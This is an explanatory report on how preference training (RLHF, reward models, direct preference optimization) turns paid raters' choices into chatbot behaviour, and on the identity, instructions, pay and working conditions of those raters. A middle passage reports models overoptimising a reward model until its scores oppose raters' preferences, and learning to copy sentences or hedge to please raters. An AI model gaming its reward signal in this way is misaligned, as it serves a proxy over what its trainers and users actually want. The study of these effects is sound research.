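# How the distance between feedback raters and users shapes what preference training teaches AI models

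## How does a stranger's rating become a chatbot's behaviour?

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which developers adjust the model using judgements of which of its answers is better. Many of those judgements come from paid raters (also called annotators or labelers in research papers), who read a request somebody else typed, compare two or more answers and mark the one they prefer. Users bring the finished model their own needs, such as a tax question or a worrying rash. Raters and users differ in who they are, what they know about the request and how a bad answer would affect them. Rater distance means these differences taken together.

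The distance between raters and users matters because the model learns from raters' choices and then answers users. It does no harm when both would pick the same answer, but when they would pick different ones, training moves the model towards the rater's choice, possibly without anyone involved noticing.

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using contractors to compare video clips one to two seconds long. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Companies still pay people for this kind of work. Anthropic's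 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms, and *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

Chatbot training no longer relies on human ratings alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training briefly, focusing on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Many developers also now use AI feedback, in which a model applies written principles in place of a human rater. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models.

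### From a request to a recorded choice

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Given a question, such a model may produce a good answer, a bad one, or more questions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing assignments. Developers therefore first train the model on sample answers that people have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then replies to requests, but it has not yet been trained on which of two passable replies is better. The rest of the method relies on people comparing answers, which they find much easier than writing excellent ones.

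Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that their landlord is keeping the deposit and asks what to do. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is short and confident, and tells the tenant to send a firm letter. Answer B is longer, asks which country the tenant lives in, and warns that a legal deadline may apply. A rater who has never met the tenant reads both and picks A.

The dataset records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The rater may have had a finer scale, with five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a binary choice before training. He adds that the preferred answer need not be correct. The rater only judged it better than the alternative, and both answers may be wrong about the law.

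Raters cannot judge every answer a model writes during training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had at most 60,000 human comparisons for a training run in which the model wrote two million answers. Developers therefore build a reward model to stand in for the rater. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on the recorded comparisons until it tends to give preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

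### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most developers turn choices into numbers with a model of paired comparison that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the probability that one beats the other. Players with equal ratings have an even chance, and as one player's lead grows, their probability of winning approaches 100% without reaching it.

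If 75% of raters choose answer A for the tenant, the left side of the equation is 0.75, so exp(−(rA − rB)) equals 1/3 and the gap rA − rB is ln 3, about 1.10. If 90% had chosen A, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.20. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change them.

The reward model learns this gap by trial and correction. For each comparison, its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If raters choose A over B three times out of four, the average penalty is 0.69 when the model predicts an even split and 0.65 when it predicts 90% for A. The penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when the prediction is exactly 75%, so the model minimises its penalty by reproducing the split among the raters, whatever caused it.

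Very different groups of raters can produce the same split. Three quarters of them may have read both answers closely and favoured A. Or half may have done so while the other half clicked at random, which gives 50% plus 25%, again 75%. The minority who chose B may have been the only raters who had ever fought a landlord over a deposit. The learned gap is 1.10 in each case, because the formula contains only a score for A and a score for B. It has no term for who judged, how carefully they judged or what happened to the tenant afterwards.

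Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, the same 75% implies a gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25. But the 10% was identical for every rater and question, so it could not account for some raters being more careful than others.

### From the score to the behaviour

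In the final stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human ratings. Raters influence the language model at this stage only through the reward model.

Developers hold the process back with a penalty for straying from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is

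r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty the model could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

Training on this objective can make a model almost never give the answer that a minority of raters preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective's exact optimum, at which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). For the tenant's two answers, the odds of A over B therefore rise by a factor of 3 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds triple. At β = 0.1 they rise about 59,000-fold, and Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. A training run may not reach the optimum, but it moves towards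 it, so the model can end up giving A almost every time even though a quarter of raters preferred B.

Some problems at this stage come from faults in the reward model rather than from the distance between rater and user. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a series of summarising models, each optimised more heavily against the same reward model, and had raters compare the results. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. In a separate test, when a person had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. So a chatbot's long-windedness, for example, may come from raters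 who like long answers, from a reward model that exaggerates a mild liking, or from both.

An accident at OpenAI showed that training follows the score even when the score reverses the raters' judgments. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, but a coding error reversed the sign of the reward during a run that continued while the researchers slept. By the end of the run, the model answered every prompt, however innocent, with sexually explicit text in fluent English.

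Many developers now skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They took the formula for the optimum and solved it for the score. The score of an answer turns out to equal β × ln(p_new/p_start) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and the formula becomes

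P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [ln(p_new(A)/p_start(A)) − ln(p_new(B)/p_start(B))]))

Direct preference optimization uses only quantities from the language model itself, so developers can train the model directly on the recorded choices. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger adjustment when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages.

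The 2025 survey describes the outcome as a model trained directly to satisfy human preferences, but those preferences are still the raters'. If 75% of raters choose A, the gap is still 1.10, now stored in the language model's own probabilities. Each entry in the dataset still holds only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

### InstructGPT and its forty raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which is unusually well documented, extended the method from narrow tasks such as summarising to the whole range of things customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's own answers, four to nine at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters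 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35 and nobody was 65 or older. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, the other two were neutral, and all 19 were glad they had done the work. The sample is tiny (22% is four people), and the contractors who did not reply may have been less content. Still, the survey gives no sign of resentment. The raters could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but good relations with their employer did not bring them closer to the users.

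Two raters who judged the same item agreed 72.6% of the time. The researchers in the earlier summarising project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time, so this rate is not evidence of sloppy work. Reasonable people differ about which answer is better. But to save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. For roughly a quarter of the pairs, a different rater would have given a different verdict, and the dataset does not record that disagreement.

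Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model had learned only the tastes of its particular raters. They recruited a second group who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The results suggest that the model had not just learned the tastes of those forty people. They are weaker evidence about users' preferences, because the second group came from the same vendors and did the same job as the first.

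The researchers acknowledge this limit in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" They name the groups whose preferences went into the model and decline to claim that it reflects human values in general. The first group is the raters, whose preferences were shaped by their instructions, by the fact that this was a paid job and by who was paying. The second is the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled the doubtful cases. The third is OpenAI's customers, who sent the prompts. The end users of the customers' products are a separate group, and their interests can clash with the customers'. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, "which is not necessarily what end-users want". The raters could not see where a given prompt or answer would appear.

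The model also affects third parties, people who do not use it but live with what it leads users to do. Ouyang and colleagues mention them, and hold that no single system can match everyone's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had argued in 2020 that, where people disagree about good behaviour, members of the affected groups should help to define it and be hired as raters. Ouyang and colleagues selected InstructGPT's raters for sensitivity to different groups, but conceded that forty mostly English-speaking contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

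### The six parts of rater distance

The InstructGPT discussion distinguishes several things that a complaint about "unrepresentative raters" would treat as one. The distance between raters and users has six parts: identity, instructions, conditions, context, stake and time. A developer can change one without changing the others. For instance, hiring tenants to rate answers about housing brings raters closer to users in identity, but the tenants still follow the company's guidelines and still have no deposit at risk.

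Identity includes the rater's age, nationality, language, beliefs and expertise. A 70-year-old who asks InstructGPT to help word a letter of condolence gets the style that appealed to a group of raters who were mostly under 35.

Raters judge an answer by the instructions they were given rather than by what the user wanted. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer listed the factors involved and stated that the result could not be predicted accurately, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions to raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge.

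Raters' pay, pace, repetition and supervision may affect what a model learns. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarising models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters nonetheless preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Raters may have favoured copied sentences because they could check them quickly. Accuracy may also explain the preference, since copying is the easiest way to be accurate and the copied summaries were accurate far more often than the paraphrased ones. The researchers acknowledged that the raters had not been measuring the quality the model was meant to learn, and that they themselves had failed to notice this.

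Context is the circumstances of a request that its text doesn't state. The tenant knows which country the flat is in and what the lease says, but the rater sees only one typed sentence. The same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of abusive language, which is harmful in a public chatbot but may help a developer build a filter to detect abuse.

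A stake is what the person judging an answer gains or loses from its real effect. The tenant may lose a month's rent, while the rater earns the same wage whether or not the landlord returns the deposit. Many raters take pride in judging well, and a company may dismiss those who judge badly, but neither depends on whether the tenant gets the money back.

The last part is time. Raters judge an answer right after reading it, before anyone has acted on it. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters to mark potentially harmful answers, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The tenant who sends the firm letter may learn three months later that the deadline has passed and that answer B was better. Even the tenant, rating the two answers on the day with their own flat and money at stake, might have preferred A.

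## Who does the rating now, and on what terms?

The forty contractors who worked on InstructGPT could ask OpenAI's researchers questions directly. Many of the people who rated AI answers in 2025 and 2026 did not know which company's model they were training. Some raters live in lower-income countries and earn a few cents per task. General raters in rich countries typically earn $15 to $20 an hour. A growing number of raters are lawyers, doctors, screenwriters and other professionals, who both judge answers and write the criteria for a good one. Their advertised pay can reach hundreds of dollars an hour.

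### The chain from AI company to rater

AI companies generally buy rating work from data vendors, which hire workers themselves or find them through staffing agencies and online platforms. Reporters and union organisers have traced this chain for Google's AI products. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters for products that include Gemini, Google's chatbot. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, says that GlobalLogic employs some of these raters directly and takes others from at least seven staffing firms. A rater from a staffing firm has a contract with that firm, which has a contract with GlobalLogic, which has a contract with Google.

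The staffing firms take a cut of raters' wages. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that agency raters at GlobalLogic earned about two thirds of what their colleagues did.

The chain also separates Google from disputes over raters' conditions. In February 2025 the union filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages on its internal forums and of firing Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, for bringing up pay. Google replied that the workers were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions (Eidelson, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, 2025). Google added that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. By May the labour board that would have ruled on the complaint had too few members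 to act.

GlobalLogic's raters know that they work on Google's products, but workers at Mercor often don't know who the customer is. Mercor is a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. English excerpts appear in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, and a longer Chinese version appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

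Managers at Mercor speak only of "the client", and projects have code names. Workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows them to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers are so afraid of breaking these terms that on public forums they replace the code names with others, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven.

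They may know just as little about the users. Dzieza describes a former journalist and marketing writer whom he calls Katya. Her second Mercor project was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real people, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. She judged, among other things, whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

Workers, in turn, hide some of their working time from the vendor. A Mercor worker whom Dzieza calls Chris read his task instructions with the time-tracking software switched off to look faster. When he ran over the limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. The recorded time for these tasks is shorter than the actual time, so anyone using it to set the next limit would set it too low.

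### Piecework in lower-income countries

Work paid by the task earns the least. In October 2025 the news agency AFP interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who works for five data-labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At the top rate, twelve tasks an hour would earn her $3. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), which carries the AFP report, also describes Remotasks, a subsidiary of the American vendor Scale AI, as paying around one cent for tasks that can take several hours.

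Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. A cent for several hours' work would fall below any minimum wage, so the two accounts cannot both be true of the same tasks. Outsiders would need the company's pay records to settle the question.

Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an 800-member association of data labellers in Nairobi, said some people work 20 hours a day or six days a week and sometimes aren't paid. No Kenyan law regulates the work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that labellers are mostly between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education.

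Much of this evidence concerns data work in general rather than comparing chatbot answers. Kanyugi labels images, and has had to outline wounds in crime-scene photographs. The Kenyan contractors whom OpenAI paid less than $2 an hour, as Time magazine revealed in 2023, were identifying violent and abusive text. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is more relevant. Its researchers contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50, nearly all of whom helped train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating answers. They worked for Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, and for its competitors. Outlier did not pay for most of the hours that workers spent in training and meetings.

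Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, also lists work at $30 to $50 an hour for specialists, including experts in Malay and people who can code in Spanish. That is well above the pay at another Scale AI subsidiary, which is at the bottom of the range.

### Hourly raters in the United States

Most of the detailed evidence about raters in rich countries is American. According to Fraizer, generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour in May 2025. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Levario, a former schoolteacher, was one of the first 25 super raters when he joined in 2023. He often graded and rewrote AI answers.

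GlobalLogic was then hiring up to 20 people a week. In the first months of 2025 it laid off hundreds, and the number of raters fell from about 1,800 in January to about 1,400 in May. Rachael Sawyer, who works there through a subcontractor, recalled that people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning.

*Ghost Workers* gives a wider picture. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for it and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Respondents therefore selected themselves, and people with complaints had more reason to reply. The union also has an interest in the result because it is trying to organise these workers. Respondents' job titles ranged from AI trainer to search quality rater and content writer, so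 not all of them judge chatbot answers. The report also has small inconsistencies, such as giving the share of independent contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another.

Respondents worked for 28 vendors, so the survey is good evidence that the conditions they describe extend beyond one bad employer. Its percentages are much weaker evidence about American raters as a whole.

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30% received pay for time without tasks. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would earn $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents received no pay for training, and 53% received none for the tests that qualify workers for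 a project. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended.

Vendors often set an "average estimated time" for each type of task. Of the 69% of respondents who worked under such limits, more than half thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, another of Google's vendors, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at the maximum time and the worker was paid nothing for it. These are individual accounts and probably among the worst, but more than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the limits, and a third did so frequently every week.

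Only 14% of respondents found the vendor's standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some workers received no explanation when a reviewer rejected their work. One former Outlier worker, a business specialist, had an answer marked down by a reviewer with no business background. Managers often told workers who complained to raise their average by submitting more good work, because appeals took too much labour.

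Only 15% of respondents considered their training highly effective, and an AI fact-checker in Florida described instructions changing three or four times in quick succession. Google had once encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 the company began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

### The professionals who write the rubrics

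By 2025, models trained on people's ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work, according to beSpacific's excerpts from Dzieza's report. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

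The test is usually a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer must contain. For the tenant trying to recover a deposit, a housing lawyer might award points for asking which country the flat is in and for warning about the legal deadline, and deduct points for citing a law that does not exist. Another person, or a model, can then score any number of answers against the list. Professionals also write ideal answers, check one another's rubrics, and invent "stumpers", requests that current models get wrong. In some projects, teams of consultants or bankers role-play a company and produce a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts, which another team uses to set tasks that the model fails.

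Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week and that it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, a figure reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If all 30,000 worked every day, they would average about $133 each a day, or roughly three hours' pay at the $45 hourly rate that first attracted Katya.

Average pay hides a wide range, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares the rates platforms advertise for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, rates for law, medicine and finance ran from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Advertised rates do not show how many hours of work people get, and for many professionals the main difficulty is getting enough hours.

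Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone hurried to claim them while a progress bar showed the supply running down. On another project, workers swapped tips for staying awake because nobody could tell them how long the tasks would last. "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not," one wrote, in a passage of Dzieza's report quoted by the blog Almost Social.

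Work on large projects is no more secure. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which relays Business Insider's reporting, Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta called Musen. The project had employed some 5,000 people at its peak, and workers had heard it would run until at least the end of the year. Mercor offered to take them back for different work.

Conditions also tended to get worse during a project. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first and also required her to stump the model, with no more time per task. For a retail specialist, the time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

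Software called Insightful monitors everything Mercor's workers do on their computers and times their work to the second. After a few minutes without typing, workers get a message asking whether they have been working, and Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. The company says it needs the monitoring to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Every data vendor forbids AI use because customers are paying for human expertise. The retail specialist switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

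### Why people take the work

Katya enjoyed her first project. The work was interesting and paid well, and she said it felt like having a real job. Chris knows award-winning producers and directors who support their families by training AI, though they don't publicize it.

Less well-paid raters also see advantages. Respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity valued remote work and flexible hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. A third of respondents reported having a disability. One contractor had caught COVID three times in a campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and went back to online work for safety. Others fit tasks around caring for small children or have made friends with colleagues. A Telus rater said the job "could be perfect" if the company addressed some of the workers' concerns. These comments carry some weight because the survey was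 meant to find problems.

Some professionals also hope the work will protect their careers. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes people betting that training AI may be the only way to stay relevant as automation spreads. The alternatives are often poor. In August 2025 Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, had over 16% fewer postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications for each. Handshake now also connects job seekers with AI training work. Nieman Lab reported that Outlier used the site to approach a new journalism graduate with no experience of data work. Even the good jobs may be short-lived, because, Dzieza argues, each will last only until models can imitate the skill it draws on.

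Most figures on the industry's workforce come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Mercor supplies the count of its professionals and the total it pays them. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises litigators who have argued before the US Supreme Court. These claims help the companies win customers, but they don't include how many hours anyone works or what a typical person earns in a month. The estimate that data labelling was a $3.8 billion market in 2024 comes from Grand View Research, a consultancy that sells market reports.

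### How much human rating remains

The growth of expert work shows that people still take part in training, but their role has changed. Automatic checks can grade programming work, and in other fields some people who might once have chosen between two answers now write the rubric for judging them. Ordinary rating also continues, as Katya's second project shows.

The number of workers is a poor measure of how much human judgement goes into a model. A rater's choice between two answers covers only that comparison, but a model can apply a rubric written by one person to thousands of answers. Thirty thousand professionals could therefore be shaping most of a model's training or only a small part of it. The retail specialist's stumpers also suggest that vendors may not know exactly how much of their human data comes from people.

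The size of the workforce is uncertain. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think that developers of the main models rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but say that public data are too limited to give an exact figure. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that Google alone may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Google does not publish the number. The companies also do not publish each project's purpose, so raters comparing answers may not know whether their choices will train a model or only test one.

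## Do raters give their own judgement or the company's?

An AI company might argue that it hardly matters who its raters are, because they apply its written rules. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat model of that name, describes more than a million comparisons by "humans applying our specified guidelines". If raters only apply guidelines, their age and nationality don't affect the feedback, and the distance that matters is between the people who wrote the guidelines and the users.

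A company's choice of raters, its instructions and even the layout of the rating screen all change the labels. But written rules do not settle the hard cases, so raters either use their own judgement or guess what the company would want. Whether that is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, which means the company has reason to follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if it disagrees.

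### One medical answer, judged in each role

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had blood in his urine for two days but feels no pain. The chatbot replies, without softening the news, that this can be a sign of bladder cancer and that he should see a doctor this week. Ten raters have to say whether the reply is harmful, and six say it is.

If the raters are extending the company's judgement, they should answer as the designers would. According to Coyne, the company should then choose people who tend to agree with it, ask them which reply best fits its policy, and check them against answers it has fixed in advance, called gold labels. A majority vote is usually enough, because the designers presumably hold one view and a rater who disagrees with it has made a mistake. If the designers think the reply is acceptable, they can overrule all six raters. The raters' distance from the patient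 does no harm here, since nobody is asking for their own reaction. But the designers' distance from him matters a great deal, because if they have never considered how a frightened person reads such a message, raters who imitate them well will repeat the oversight.

The raters might instead give evidence about a fact, such as whether blunt replies get patients to a doctor sooner or scare them into staying at home. The company should then choose raters for what they know and ask them to judge from that knowledge. It should choose doctors, and perhaps patients who have had such news themselves, because outsiders often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt someone. Agreement between raters is a useful check, since they are all looking for the same answer.

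A majority vote also makes sense here, for a reason Condorcet gave in the eighteenth century. If eleven people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, because most people misunderstand the symptom, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further. So a doctor thirty years older than the patient, from another country, may be a better rater than a neighbour of the patient's own age.

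Whether the reply is unacceptably cold depends on what people think of it. To find out, the company needs a pool of raters that resembles the community, or people who know its views unusually well, and it should ask them whether most people would object. Gold labels and agreement tests are unsuitable here because they remove the disagreement that the company is trying to measure. The company should record "60% object" rather than "harmful", although training can still turn a modest majority in the data into near-certainty in the chatbot. Distance between raters and users is a problem whenever the pool's views differ from those of the people who will read such replies.

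Raters with authority decide the question instead of reporting on it. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They would have to be a random, representative sample of the public, and the company would have to consent to their authority over it. The company would ask them whether the chatbot should be able to give this reply at all, and could not dismiss them for disagreeing with it or with one another. Such votes are usually settled by majority rule, though Coyne leaves open whether that is always fair. Using an unrepresentative group would be wrong even if it reached the same verdict as a representative one, because it would have no right to decide. Few paid raters could claim this role, and Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater gains any authority just by having the job.

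Coyne advises breaking a word like "harmful" into separate questions, each with its own raters and procedure. People with the relevant knowledge would judge whether a medication dose is correct. The company could choose between an excited and a neutral tone, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The public would decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Meta took a small step in this direction with Llama 2, for which raters followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

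This division does not settle the case of the blunt reply, because Coyne would leave tone mainly to the company, but here the tone is the possible harm. Somebody has to decide whether to treat the reply as a question of tone or of harm, and how much coldness should count against accuracy. Coyne accepts that the weighting problem remains, and proposes asking again whether the company, the evidence or the public should settle it. The company will make that decision unless it deliberately hands it to someone else.

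### How OpenAI's view reached InstructGPT's raters

InstructGPT's raters mostly had the first role. Ouyang and colleagues chose them partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, looking for a score of about six. The researchers also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for, because they wanted a team that could cover many groups and they could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

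Coyne considers this mixture inconsistent, which is a fair objection. The agreement tests reward candidates for making the same judgements as OpenAI's researchers, while the last question is meant to find people who notice things the researchers miss. A candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it on the first test.

The screening did not make the raters noticeably more uniform. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group that OpenAI recruited without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures don't measure how often either group agreed with the researchers, which is what the test selected for.

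OpenAI's instructions had a clearer effect on what counted as a good answer. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions did let a much more helpful answer beat one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" fields such as medical advice. A rater comparing the blunt reply about bladder cancer with a gentler, vaguer one could therefore have preferred the blunt reply in training and the gentle one in evaluation, without changing her mind about either. The researchers explained that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that building them into training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The training data therefore reflected the company's instructions but not its considered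 judgement of what makes a good answer.

They suspected that the instruction to reward humility had taught the model to hedge. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model on ratings collected without that instruction.

Even with these detailed rules, raters had to fall back on their own taste in borderline cases. The guiding principle was to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which encouraged raters to imagine being the user. Coyne argues that InstructGPT's raters could not have known whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm, their own or the community's. That is a little harsh, because a page of definitions and examples followed the sentence he criticises, and all 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions made their task clear. But raters who understood the task could still have had different ideas of harm.

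### Obedience and its limits

Many data workers cannot ask researchers about doubtful cases, as InstructGPT's raters could. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. The workers either used one of three online platforms in Venezuela or worked at an outsourcing company in Argentina. Most of them labelled images, posts or search results, so the study is about how instructions work in the industry, and only indirectly about chatbots.

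Clients in the study wanted workers' answers to match their own interpretation. "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," a machine learning engineer in Germany told the researchers, and he traced the guidelines to what his customers wanted. The Argentine company held "criteria alignment" meetings, where a team made sure everyone thought the same way. When in doubt, its workers generally deferred to the client because they thought the client knew what the system was for. Under the instructions on the platforms, workers could be banned or lose their pay for inaccurate answers, meaning answers that didn't match the client's.

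One set of instructions told workers that the client valued their "individual opinion", and a few lines later that those who gave low-quality responses would be banned without pay. A worker who needs the money will read that as a request for the client's opinion. Coyne worries that companies can use such data for "responsibility laundering". If a company steers ratings and then presents them as the independent view of experts or the public, some of the responsibility for a harmful answer seems to pass to the raters, though the company made the decisions.

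There are good reasons to want raters to label uniformly. Cecilia, a platform worker, told the researchers that her platform taught new workers to "think like a machine and not like a human", because if one of them labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car may learn the wrong behaviour. That reasoning seems right for police cars but works less well for hate speech. Gonzalo, another platform worker, said the instructions came with many examples, but the real posts were never so simple, so he had to interpret the context himself. He would then be marked wrong if the client saw it differently. His example was "kick the latinos out", which he said the client would not regard as hateful.

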